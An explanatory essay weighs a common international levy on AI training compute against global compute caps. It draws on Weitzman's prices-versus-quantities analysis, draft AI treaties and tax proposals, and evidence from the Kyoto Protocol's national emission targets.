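# Common AI Levies or Global Compute Caps: Which Form Should an International Agreement Take?

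## What are a common AI levy and a global compute cap?

A common AI levy and a global compute cap are two forms that an international agreement on advanced AI could take. Suppose two governments want to slow the riskiest AI development, and each is willing to act if the other does. Under a common levy, every developer in either country would pay at least a certain charge for each unit of computing power and decide for itself how much to use. Under a cap, either no developer could train a system above a certain size, or neither country could use more than a certain total amount of computing power. Climate negotiators had the same choice in the 1990s, when the Kyoto Protocol set national emission targets while some economists argued for a common carbon price. As of late 2026, no group of states has agreed on a levy or a cap for AI.

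### Compute and the size of a training run

A levy or a cap must apply to something measurable, and the usual candidate is compute, meaning the processing power used to train or run AI systems and the chips that supply it. Developers build a modern AI system by training it, which means running a program over a very large body of data until the system can perform tasks that nobody programmed into it directly. The size of a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the most compute-intensive part of AI development. The compute a run needs depends mainly on the size of the model, the volume of data and the number of times the developer reuses that data.

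Sastry and colleagues argue for regulating compute rather than the other ingredients of AI because chips are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy. Outsiders can detect a large training run because it takes thousands of specialized chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. Governments can also keep chips from a buyer, and only a few firms control the key steps of chip manufacture. However, compute is only a proxy for danger. One limit Sastry and colleagues list is that some narrow models need little compute but have dangerous capabilities, and a levy or cap on compute would do little about those models.

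Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The training took OpenAI 90 to 100 days. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that, by December 2025, a single Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could have done 23 runs of that size every month.

The largest training run with a published estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 24 times the compute used for GPT-4. Grok 4 already held this record in September 2025, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question whose background notes add that the exact figures for most leading models are often proprietary. Yet the compute behind the leading language models grows fivefold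 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and one more year at that rate would put the largest run near 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The most likely reason the record still stands is that developers have not disclosed their newer figures, and an agreement written in FLOP would first have to make them report those figures.

### Why each state restrains itself too little

An externality is an effect of an activity on people who have no say in it and are not compensated for it. Factory smoke is the textbook case. If advanced AI can cause harm across borders, for instance by helping someone start an epidemic, the state that hosts the developer collects much of the profit but bears only part of the expected harm.

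Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten equal states would lose 30 by restraining its own developers, and that doing so would lower the expected harm by 10 in all ten. The world would gain 100 for a loss of 30. But a state that acts alone loses 30 and gains only 10, so it does nothing. If all ten act, each loses 30 and gains 100, which leaves it 70 better off. If nine act and the tenth stays out, the tenth loses nothing and ends up 90 better off rather than 70. Economists call this free-riding, and it is why good intentions in each state do not add up to enough restraint.

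Nordhaus (2005), in *Life After Kyoto*, groups climate change with nuclear proliferation, avian flu and the decline of ocean fisheries as problems of global public goods. He distinguishes two kinds of these goods. Nearly everyone readily sees the right policy for a "focal" good, such as no smallpox or no nuclear explosions. The right amount of an "economic" good lies between nothing and everything, so governments have to weigh costs and benefits that nobody can measure well. AI training looks mostly economic, since few governments want none of it. But someone who believes that systems beyond a certain size would be catastrophic will see the problem as focal and lean toward a flat limit.

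### Fixing a price or fixing an amount

Suppose one regulator had full authority over all developers, with no other states to consider. The economist Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) works out when such a regulator should charge for an activity and when it should ration it. If the regulator knows all the costs and benefits, the choice makes no difference, because for every limit there is a price that leads to the same amount. If the regulator is unsure, a price fixes the cost of the last unit of restraint but leaves the amount of restraint uncertain, while a quantity does the reverse. Neither will turn out exactly right, but other things being equal, quantities do better on average if and only if the benefits of restraint curve more sharply than its costs.

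A levy of one dollar per 10¹⁸ FLOP, for example, would have added about $21 million to the cost of GPT-4 and $500 million to that of Grok 4. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so the levy would have roughly doubled the bill. We don't know whether Anthropic would have paid the levy or trained a smaller model, so the effect of a levy on compute use is uncertain. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would have limited the compute used to train the model, but it would still have been unclear how much useful work the world gave up as a result.

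The algebra behind the result is short. Let q be the amount of restraint, say the compute that developers forgo, with benefit B(q) and cost C(q). Each further unit brings less benefit than the one before (B″ is negative) and costs more (C″ is positive). The regulator's estimate of the cost of one more unit is off by an unknown error with variance σ². Under a price, developers restrain themselves less when restraint turns out to be expensive and more when it turns out to be cheap, which saves σ²/(2C″) on average. The same flexibility makes the amount swing, and because benefits curve, the swings lose σ²|B″|/(2C″²) on average. Weitzman's measure of the advantage of prices over quantities is the difference between the two, for costs and benefits that are close to quadratic near the target:

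Δ = σ² (B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

A positive Δ favours the price, a negative one the quantity.

Several of Weitzman's examples of sharply curved benefits involve thresholds, such as the pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming, or the level of defence that just neutralizes an opponent's offence. The formula favours a cap if danger rises steeply beyond some size of training run, with the cap set near that size, and a levy if each extra unit of compute adds about the same risk. Which of these describes AI is an open question, and much of the disagreement between supporters of levies and supporters of caps is about the answer.

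The same paper also shows that uncertainty about benefits drops out of the formula, so being unsure how dangerous AI is does not by itself favour a levy or a cap. This uncertainty does matter when costs and benefits move together. If restraint is most expensive when the world most needs it, the case for a cap is stronger, because under a levy developers would cut back on restraint at the worst time. AI plausibly fits that description. If compute turned out to yield more capability than the regulator expected, restraint would mean giving up larger profits but also avoiding larger dangers.

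The other result is that the argument for prices is stronger when there are more independent producers. A single price leads producers who can cut back cheaply to do so more than those who find it expensive. In Weitzman's model, this sorting is worth nothing when producers' costs rise and fall together. Christoph observes in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* that a handful of firms do most of the frontier work. These firms also use broadly similar methods. This argument for prices is therefore probably weaker for AI than for carbon, which comes from many different sources.

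### What changes between states

Weitzman set aside politics, law, monitoring and enforcement to isolate the economics. Between states, these make up most of the problem, beginning with who joins. A national regulator can order a firm to pay or to stop. But Nordhaus notes that under the international law that grew out of the 1648 Treaty of Westphalia, a sovereign state takes on obligations only with its own consent, and no majority of countries can legally force a free-rider into an agreement. The tenth state in the example above does best by staying out, and each of the other nine can make the same calculation.

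Weitzman argues in *Internalizing the Climate Externality* that a climate agreement cannot work without an international mechanism to coordinate targets, verify that countries meet them and punish those that do not. An AI agreement would need the same kind of mechanism, and its inspectors would have to ask about chips, data centres and training runs, which companies and armed forces prefer not to discuss in detail.

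The third question is how to divide compute and money among countries, which start from very unequal positions. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Limits proportional to present use would preserve that lead, while limits proportional to population would give large allowances to countries with hardly any chips. Levy revenue can stay with the government that collects it, but trade in national allowances sends payments across borders. Weitzman thought that voters in the paying countries might not accept such visible transfers.

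### Three forms of agreement

A common levy is a charge on AI activity that every party agrees to impose at or above a single negotiated rate. Each party keeps the revenue it collects unless the agreement provides otherwise. The parties must also choose what to charge for, such as FLOP, hours of chip time or chip purchases. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. If that trend continues, a fixed charge in dollars per FLOP would double relative to the cost of the hardware every 1.7 years, while a levy set as a percentage of the chips' purchase price would stay proportional to that price.

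A compute cap is any agreed quantity limit on compute, and the term covers two different things. The first is a per-run ceiling, which limits the compute of any single training run and is the same for every state. It rules out the largest systems but doesn't limit total compute. Under a ceiling at the size of GPT-4's training run, the Atlanta data centre could still have done its 23 runs a month. Developers might also split a large project into pieces that each stay under the ceiling, a problem Christoph raises for any scheme based on thresholds. A fixed ceiling also restricts more of the industry every year. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's data, Grok-3, appeared in February 2025. On current trends, there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

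The second kind of cap is the national quota, which limits the total compute that one state may own or use in a period but sets no separate limit on the size of single runs. A state with a quota of 10²⁷ FLOP a year could use it for 47 runs the size of GPT-4, or for one run twice as large as Grok 4's. The parties have to agree on a quota for each state. They may let states sell what they do not use, which creates a market price for compute that works much like a levy for developers, but the parties still have to negotiate the initial quotas. Agreeing on a worldwide total first does not help, because no state has a limit to follow until the parties divide that total.

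In 1974 Weitzman called the fact that a planner sets one price but a separate quantity for each producer "a pretty thin reed" on which to rest a case for prices. But states, unlike a planner, have to bargain over the quantities. In the later paper, Weitzman made the contrast between one price and a separate quota for each nation a main part of his case for a common carbon price, though he conceded that the argument was a plausible conjecture he could not prove.

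That argument compares one number with many. In the climate dispute, it also compared price with quantity, because the proposed quantities were national targets like Kyoto's. For AI, a quantity can also be a single number, since a per-run ceiling is the same for everyone, just as a common price is. If Weitzman's conjecture is right, it is a reason to avoid national quotas, but not a reason to prefer a levy to a per-run ceiling. The experience of Kyoto is likewise evidence about national quotas, and it applies to per-run ceilings only where the problems came from something other than dividing up shares, such as enforcement or withdrawal.

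The same levy rate or compute cap would burden some states much more than others. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP does not currently constrain a state whose developers cannot reach it, and a levy falls mostly on the few states that host the data centres. Those states would bear nearly all of the immediate burden under either form, and could reasonably ask for something in return.

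## Which levies and caps have been proposed for AI?

Researchers have drafted several international caps on AI training since 2023, some as complete treaty texts. There are at least as many proposals for AI taxes, but most of their supporters want a single country to raise money, and few are concerned with dangerous systems. A government that wanted a cap could therefore start from an existing draft, while one that wanted a common levy on risk would have to combine parts of other proposals.

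### Ceilings on training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a non-profit that wants to halt work toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need advance approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors would monitor those runs. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI data centres, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

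Developers usually refine a model with further training after the main training run, which is known as post-training. A ban on large new models would not stop them from improving old ones this way, so the draft also limits post-training to 10²³ FLOP, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains. People could keep using models of any size that predate the agreement, and the parties could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology.

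The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is far below the compute used to train today's largest models. A training run of that size costs about a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which Scher and colleagues call near-frontier models, took roughly four and five times as much compute, respectively. GPT-4 took 21 times as much, and Grok 4 about 500 times.

The institute proposes such a low limit mainly because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need. Developers can use small runs to forecast a large model's error in predicting text, but they can't infer from that error what the model will be able to do. The forecasts also assume that algorithms and data stay the same. The institute compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. It adds that today's best models may already be close to some dangerous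 capabilities, since AI companies have said they cannot rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

Progress in algorithms is another reason. The institute cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to about a third each year, and it expects an agreement to take one or two years to come into force. After two years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match the capability of one that uses 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, which is more than either DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B took. The draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms.

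A low ceiling is harder to enforce, because small runs are harder to detect than large ones. The institute calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a developer would risk discovery for two years. But the same chips would pass 10²² FLOP in about a week. The approval rule for smaller runs would therefore depend largely on developers' honesty when their clusters are just small enough to escape monitoring.

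Uncertainty about how much compute is dangerous is a good reason for a strict limit, but a weaker reason to set that limit as a quantity rather than a price. In Weitzman's formula, caps do better than levies when danger rises steeply near the cap. If the dangerous threshold could be anywhere across several orders of magnitude of compute, the expected danger rises gradually, and the formula favours a cap less clearly. However, if the possible loss is human extinction, the right levy might be so high that no developer would pay it, which would make it effectively a ban.

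An earlier draft treaty, Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed the same ceiling, a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP. It also proposed a "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP, above which developers would have to show that they follow safety rules. The parties would review the ceiling every year in Geneva, and an international agency could lift it once the agency had compelling evidence that it could build more powerful systems safely. The treaty would take effect once any two countries ratified it, so it could begin without the United States or China, both of which Scher and colleagues treat as essential.

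The wording of this treaty would cause two problems. It bans developing, possessing or using systems above the ceiling, with no exception for existing models, so it would outlaw GPT-4. It also defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers. Developers now do most of their training with less precise 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and on a literal reading these operations would not count toward the ceiling.

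*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) focuses on how governments could enforce a compute cap. Its proposed "Compute Pause Button" is a set of controls that would keep developers from getting enough computing power for a forbidden run, including limits built into chips, registers of chip owners and quotas on chip production. The paper mentions 10²⁵ FLOP as a figure that regulators often cite. It also suggests adjusting the cap whenever a new model matches the performance of earlier leading models with less compute. For example, if developers could get the same test results with half the compute, regulators might halve the cap.

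The physicist Anthony Aguirre would set the limit much higher. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, he proposes a hard cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total compute that goes into any model's output, and a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on the speed at which a model runs. Developers would report their compute once it reached 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Each country would impose these limits on the AI systems it hosts, under an international agreement that includes at least the United States and China.

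A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is twice the compute used to train Grok 4. If the largest training runs have kept growing fivefold a year since then, they would have passed the cap within about five months, so it may already constrain some developers. Aguirre concedes that a cap this high would probably not prevent systems powerful enough to cause serious disruption, and relies on liability to address those. Developers of AI that is highly capable, general and autonomous would have to pay for the harm it causes even if they were not at fault. This liability works somewhat like a price on risk, so Aguirre in effect combines a compute cap for the worst case with a price on lesser risks.

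*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews other proposals. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would reserve training runs above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban all runs above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Trager and colleagues suggest regulating runs from 10²⁴ FLOP, and the campaign group PauseAI suggests 10²⁵ FLOP. Existing laws also use compute thresholds, but only to decide which developers must meet extra requirements.

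| Proposal or law | Oversight begins (FLOP) | Ban begins (FLOP) | Known models above the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120B, GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 4 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | 10²⁴ | The same five, but people could keep using them |
| Bilge | 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 4 |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | No fixed ban | – |
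| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | No fixed ban | – |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | None with a published estimate |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | No fixed ban | – |
| US Executive Order 14110 (no longer in force) | 10²⁶ | No fixed ban | – |

The ceilings in the proposed bans differ by a factor of 1,000, so their supporters disagree widely about where the danger begins. Every ban in the table sets a per-run ceiling rather than a national quota. The production quotas proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues come closer to national quotas, because they would limit the world's supply of chips and somebody would have to decide who may make and buy them.

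### Tradable permits

Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, proposes a system that combines a cap on compute with a price for using it. A regulator decides which training runs count as high-stakes, based on their compute and other signs of capability. It caps the total compute these runs can use in a given period and auctions permits, which developers can trade. The number of permits a developer needs depends on the size of the run and on a risk multiplier, which independent evaluators help to set. Random audits and escalating penalties are meant to make compliance cheaper than evasion.

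Suppose, with invented numbers, that a permit for 10¹⁸ FLOP costs $1 and two developers each plan a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The first has strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.5, so it pays $50 million. The second has weak safeguards and a multiplier of 2, so it pays $200 million. It could save up to $150 million by improving its safeguards, an incentive that a plain ceiling does not provide.

The multipliers also loosen the cap. If every developer earned a multiplier of 0.5, together they could use twice the compute the cap nominally allows. This is reasonable if the evaluators measure risk well, but Scholefield and colleagues report that experts generally consider AI evaluation an immature science. If evaluators were too generous, total compute would rise without any reduction in risk.

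Christoph concedes that compute is not the same as harm and that permits would be only one layer of regulation. Carbon markets took years to calibrate, and governments at first handed out too many permits. He also worries that governments could use the monitoring system to spy on private research. He suggests that coalitions of states recognize each other's audits and that auction revenue fund auditors and evaluation facilities in countries that lack them. He does not say whether the regulator would be national or international. If each state ran its own system, its cap would work as a national quota for high-stakes runs. A single international auction would avoid negotiations over quotas, but states would have to negotiate over the revenue instead.

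*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a similar permit market for the compute that companies use to run their models. The market is meant to reduce emissions and let universities and small firms profit from being efficient, and it would do little to stop a company from training a dangerous model.

### Taxes on compute and AI services

Supporters of AI taxes are mostly concerned about public budgets. Governments depend heavily on taxing wages, and this revenue will shrink if AI replaces workers. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, cite a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from labour, as a share of national income:

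(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε is an elasticity that governs how the taxable labour base responds to taxes. If ε is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, a rise in α from 40% to 70% would cut the maximum from 46% to 26% of national income.

Governments could replace this revenue by taxing either the machines or what people buy from them. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue in *Future tax policy* that taxes on AI should distinguish final services from productive investment. They are more favourable to taxing services, and think that taxing the resources highly advanced AI systems accumulate may become desirable in the longer term.

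Irwin and colleagues propose taxing AI services through a token tax. Tokens are the pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that language models process and providers bill for. Under a 10% tax, a provider would pay the government ten cents for every dollar of tokens it bills. The cloud company that runs the model would check the token count and report the tax due. Only sales to final consumers would be taxed, and small AI companies would be exempt. The money would go to the country where the customer lives, so countries without their own AI companies would also benefit. However, tokens are awkward to tax because different models split the same sentence into different numbers of them.

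The token tax has a large gap as a way to reduce catastrophic risk, because a company that trains a very powerful model and uses it only internally sells no tokens and owes nothing. A tax on training compute would apply to that company. Irwin and colleagues accept that such a tax may be easier to audit, but object that compute is an unstable measure of economic value. If a developer finds a way to produce the same output with half the FLOP, its tax bill halves even though the output is worth as much as before.

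Irwin and colleagues warn that the United States or China could threaten tariffs against a country that taxes tokens, as the United States did when European countries taxed digital services. They therefore recommend regional agreements by "coalitions of the willing", since a group with a market the size of the EU's is harder to intimidate than a single state.

Most other proposals are for the United States alone. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies and automation, as well as general tax reforms. It sorts all 34 by whether local, state or federal government could adopt them, and has no international category. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill that would start a public wealth fund with a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares. Another bill, described in Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*,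 would tax certain uses of AI, especially those that lead to job cuts.

A few taxes aim to change behaviour rather than raise revenue. Bornstein and Bedi cite a 2024 proposal by Hebous and Vernon-Lin to charge data centres $0.052 per kilowatt-hour to reduce emissions, but object that it would encourage companies to move and would penalize data centres that run on clean energy. The world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, according to an International Energy Agency estimate quoted by Christoph, so a worldwide tax at the proposed rate would raise around $22 billion a year if they did not reduce their electricity use.

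In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) opposes any tax on compute, citing the standard result in public finance that governments should tax final consumption rather than inputs to production. Compute is an input to drug discovery, weather forecasting and much else, so taxing it would raise costs throughout the economy. He quotes Korinek and Lockwood's comparison with "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". He also doubts that lawmakers could define taxable compute, since any definition would be either narrow enough for firms to avoid or broad enough to cover everything with a processor. He expects the tax to raise little revenue, and argues that if only the United States imposed it, companies would move training to Canada or the Gulf states.

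These are strong objections to a compute tax as a source of revenue. In reply, Bayesian Investor's *Compute Tax* (2026) defends it only as an emergency measure, for a government that already collects nearly all it can from better taxes and still risks a debt spiral. But Albrecht's main argument applies less well to a levy on risk. The rule against taxing inputs assumes that using them does not harm outsiders, and where it does, economists usually recommend a charge equal to the harm. Albrecht answers that compute may instead benefit outsiders, for example by making later chips cheaper, in which case governments should perhaps subsidize it, though he is sceptical of such arguments in either direction. Low revenue would not mean that a risk levy had failed, because the levy might raise little by discouraging large training runs. His worry that training would move abroad is an objection to a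 national levy and a reason to prefer a common one.

### Where the proposals leave a gap

The proposed caps are mostly international and meant for safety, while the levies are mostly national and meant for revenue. Two of the tax proposals are international, but they are also about revenue. Saadoun (2026), in *Taxing Tech in Age of AI Could Fund Human Rights*, sees a planned United Nations tax treaty as a chance to tax technology companies better, and DT Next's *Global tax reform is the key to a fair AI economy* calls for a multilateral framework that taxes AI profits where companies earn them. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to the safety purpose of the caps. They include catastrophic risk among the harms that AI companies impose on others, and argue that taxes could discourage harmful activity and pay for AI oversight. However, their examples are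 American, and they treat the movement of AI work to other countries as a limitation of taxes rather than a subject for a treaty.

Faivre and Cen also point out a political advantage of taxes. The US Congress can pass a tax bill by simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 of the 100 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. This may help explain why American proposals so often take the form of a tax. It could also help the United States enact a common levy after agreeing to one.

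None of these proposals is for an international levy on catastrophic risk, but together they contain most of what one would need.

A levy could charge developers for the compute they use beyond 10²⁵ FLOP in any training run, including post-training. The EU AI Act and Aguirre's reporting rule already use this threshold. It would exempt nearly all universities and small firms, and developers who slightly exceeded it would owe little. Unlike a token tax, the levy would also cover models that a company never sells.

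Every party would charge at least a **floor rate** of one dollar per 10¹⁸ FLOP, as in the earlier example. With the first 10²⁵ FLOP exempt, the levy on GPT-4 would have been $11 million instead of $21 million, while the levy on Grok 4 would have been only 2% lower. The rate is only an illustration, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the harm that each unit of compute may cause. It would also have to rise regularly. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, the rate must triple each year to keep the charge on that capability constant. The parties could add Christoph's risk multipliers, but they would have to agree on common ones, or a state could undercut the floor by giving its own companies generous ratings.

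The country where a data centre is located would collect the levy through its tax authority, using the operator's records. Christoph notes that cloud providers already track use by the hour. Irwin and colleagues would rather collect the levy where customers live. That suits a tax on sales, but a model has no customers yet while it is being trained.

Each government would keep the levy it collects, perhaps minus a small share for joint inspections. Thirty runs of 10²⁶ FLOP would raise $2.7 billion, which is small for a national budget but large for an inspectorate. Most of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States, so the US government would collect most of the revenue. That would make the levy easier for it to accept, but would give countries without large data centres little financial reason to join.

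## What did the Kyoto Protocol's national targets achieve?

No draft AI treaty sets national quotas for compute, so most of the evidence on how quotas work between states comes from climate policy. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in December 1997, set emission targets for 38 industrialized countries. Every country that stayed in the agreement complied, but the targets were so loose that most could do so with little effort. Economists still disagree about whether the Protocol reduced emissions.

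### How the targets worked

Each target limited a country's average annual emissions from 2008 to 2012 to a percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990. Together the targets amounted to a cut of about 5%, but they varied widely. Japan had to cut its emissions by 6%, Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, and Australia could emit 8% more. The 15 countries that then made up the European Union took on a joint cut of 8% and divided it among themselves. Luxembourg had to cut its emissions by 28%, while Portugal could raise them by 27%. China, India and other developing countries had no targets.

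A country received one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases, that its target permitted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and had to cut 6%. It would receive 94 million allowances a year, or 470 million for the five years. If it emitted 480 million tonnes over that time, it would need 10 million more allowances or credits. Morel and Shishlov (2014), in *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol*, describe three ways to get them:

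- It could buy spare allowances from another country with a target.
- It could pay for a project that reduced emissions in another country with a target, and receive some of that country's allowances in return. The Protocol called this joint implementation.
- It could pay for a project in a developing country and receive new credits, under the Clean Development Mechanism.

Purchases and joint implementation moved allowances between countries without changing the total. The Clean Development Mechanism increased the total, because developing countries had no allowances to give up. Its projects were therefore supposed to achieve reductions that would not have happened anyway, but nobody can directly observe what would have happened without a project.

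The protocol's compliance rules (UNFCCC 2005) created a committee with one branch to help countries meet their targets and another to enforce them. The enforcement branch could bar a country from emissions trading and deduct 1.3 times its excess emissions from its allowances for the next period. For example, a country that exceeded its limit by 10 million tonnes would lose 13 million future allowances. But countries still had to negotiate their targets for the next period, and they could refuse to take one. Morel and Shishlov add that the parties never adopted the amendments behind these sanctions, so the only penalty in practice was bad publicity.

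### Who met the targets

*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found that 27 of the 36 countries that took part throughout kept their emissions within their targets. The other nine were Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland. Together they exceeded their targets by only about 1% of the emissions the Protocol allowed the whole group, and all nine complied by using allowances or credits from elsewhere. The table gives some of the results Morel and Shishlov calculated from preliminary data.

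| Country | Target | Change in emissions from base year to 2008–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | −21% | −24.3% |
| United Kingdom | −12.5% | −23.4% |
| Spain | +15% | +20.0% |
| Japan | −6% | −2.5% |
| Australia | +8% | +3.2% |
| Russia | 0% | −36.4% |
| Ukraine | 0% | −57.2% |
| Canada (withdrew) | −6% | +18.5% |
| United States (never ratified) | −7% | +9.5% |

Japan was one of the largest buyers, with 226 million allowances and 172 million project credits by the end of 2013. Estonia sold 72.6 million allowances to Austria, Spain, Luxembourg and Japanese companies for €388 million, or about €5 each, and promised to spend the money on reducing emissions at home.

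As a group, the 36 countries had to cut their emissions by 4% but cut them by 24%. Shishlov and colleagues estimate the difference at 2.4 billion tonnes a year and attribute 2.2 billion tonnes of it to "hot air", the critics' term for the surplus allowances of Russia, Ukraine and other formerly communist countries.

### Where the surplus came from

When the economies of the Soviet Union and its allies collapsed, their emissions fell sharply. By 1997, these countries were emitting 2.2 billion tonnes a year less than in the base year. Because the targets were set relative to the base year, Russia and Ukraine received allowances for factories that had stopped running. Morel and Shishlov report that the negotiators knew this and expected the United States to buy many of the spare allowances. If the targets had taken account of the reductions before 1997, the 36 countries would have had to cut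 their emissions by 22.5% instead of 4%.

The surplus also weakened the rules for joint implementation projects. Ukraine had far more allowances than it needed, so it risked nothing by approving projects that would have gone ahead anyway. For example, it credited nitric acid plants for reductions measured against the most lenient baseline possible, while France, which had few allowances to spare, used a much stricter one. Russia and Ukraine issued more than 90% of all joint implementation credits.

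Carbon Market Watch's *The EU's hot air* (2015) estimated that at least 11 billion allowances were left over from the first period, and its *Empty targets* (2019) estimated 14.1 billion. The 36 countries together had emitted about 12 billion tonnes in the base year, so the leftover allowances would have covered roughly a year of their emissions at that rate.

In Doha in 2012, the parties tried to prevent a new surplus of allowances in the second period (2013–2020). Ukraine had offered to stay 24% below its 1990 emissions, but that would have let it emit 81% more than it did in 2008–2010. The new rules limited each country's allowances to its 2008–2010 emissions, which for Ukraine meant staying 58% below 1990. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan objected and said they might not take part, which shows that surplus allowances are hard to remove once countries expect them.

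### Countries that stayed out or left

In July 1997, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against any climate agreement that set limits for industrialized countries without new commitments from developing countries in the same period. The Kyoto Protocol was such an agreement, and the United States never ratified it. To meet its Kyoto target, the country would have had to emit 15% less in 2008–2012 than it did, or buy allowances for the difference.

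The Protocol could enter into force only when at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialized countries with at least 55% of that group's 1990 emissions. After the United States withdrew its support in 2001, the others could not reach the emissions threshold without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, arguably in exchange for European support for its bid to join the World Trade Organization, as Morel and Shishlov note, and the Protocol took effect in 2005. By then, meeting the targets collectively required little effort. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) found that, without the United States, the Russian and Ukrainian surplus would roughly cover all the other countries' shortfall. The financial crisis then cut industrialized countries' annual emissions by 1.5 billion tonnes between 2007 and 2009.

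Canada did ratify, but its emissions rose and it bought almost no allowances. In December 2011 it announced that it would leave, which the Protocol allowed with a year's notice. The government claimed that staying would cost $14 billion. Morel and Shishlov estimate that Canada was 728 million allowances short, which implies a price of about $20 each. By 2014 project credits cost around 10 cents, so Canada could have covered the gap for $70 to $80 million. The government could not have known in 2011 how far prices would fall, but the low price shows that paying would have achieved little, because hardly anyone else needed the credits.

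Emissions grew fastest in the countries without targets. World emissions rose by 37% between 1990 and 2010, and by 2010 the 36 countries bound by targets accounted for only 24% of the total. The Clean Development Mechanism paid for reductions in countries without targets, mainly China, India, South Korea, Brazil and Mexico, but it also gave them a reason to avoid targets, because they could sell credits without accepting any limit. Japan, Russia and New Zealand refused targets for the second period, and the remaining targets covered less than 15% of world emissions.

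### Did the Protocol reduce emissions?

A country can meet its target without the Protocol having caused the reduction. To measure the Protocol's effect, economists have to estimate what each country would have emitted without it.

Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso (2015), in *Did the Kyoto Protocol fail?*, estimate that countries with targets emitted 7% less carbon dioxide than they would have without them. Using data on 170 countries from 1992 to 2009, they compared how emissions changed in countries that took on targets and in similar countries that did not (difference-in-differences). They matched each country that had a target with one that did not but had been about equally likely to accept one, given the growth of its economy, population and emissions. The estimated reduction was 19% before matching and 10% after it. A further statistical weighting lowered it to 7%, the figure they consider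 most reliable. They concede that rich countries might have made the same effort without the Protocol.

Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, dispute this result. Difference-in-differences assumes that both groups' emissions would have followed the same trend without the Protocol, but before 1997 emissions were already fairly flat in industrialized countries and rising in most others. Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso's comparison of high-income countries has a similar problem, because the two groups' emissions diverged from the early 1990s, years before any country ratified the Protocol.

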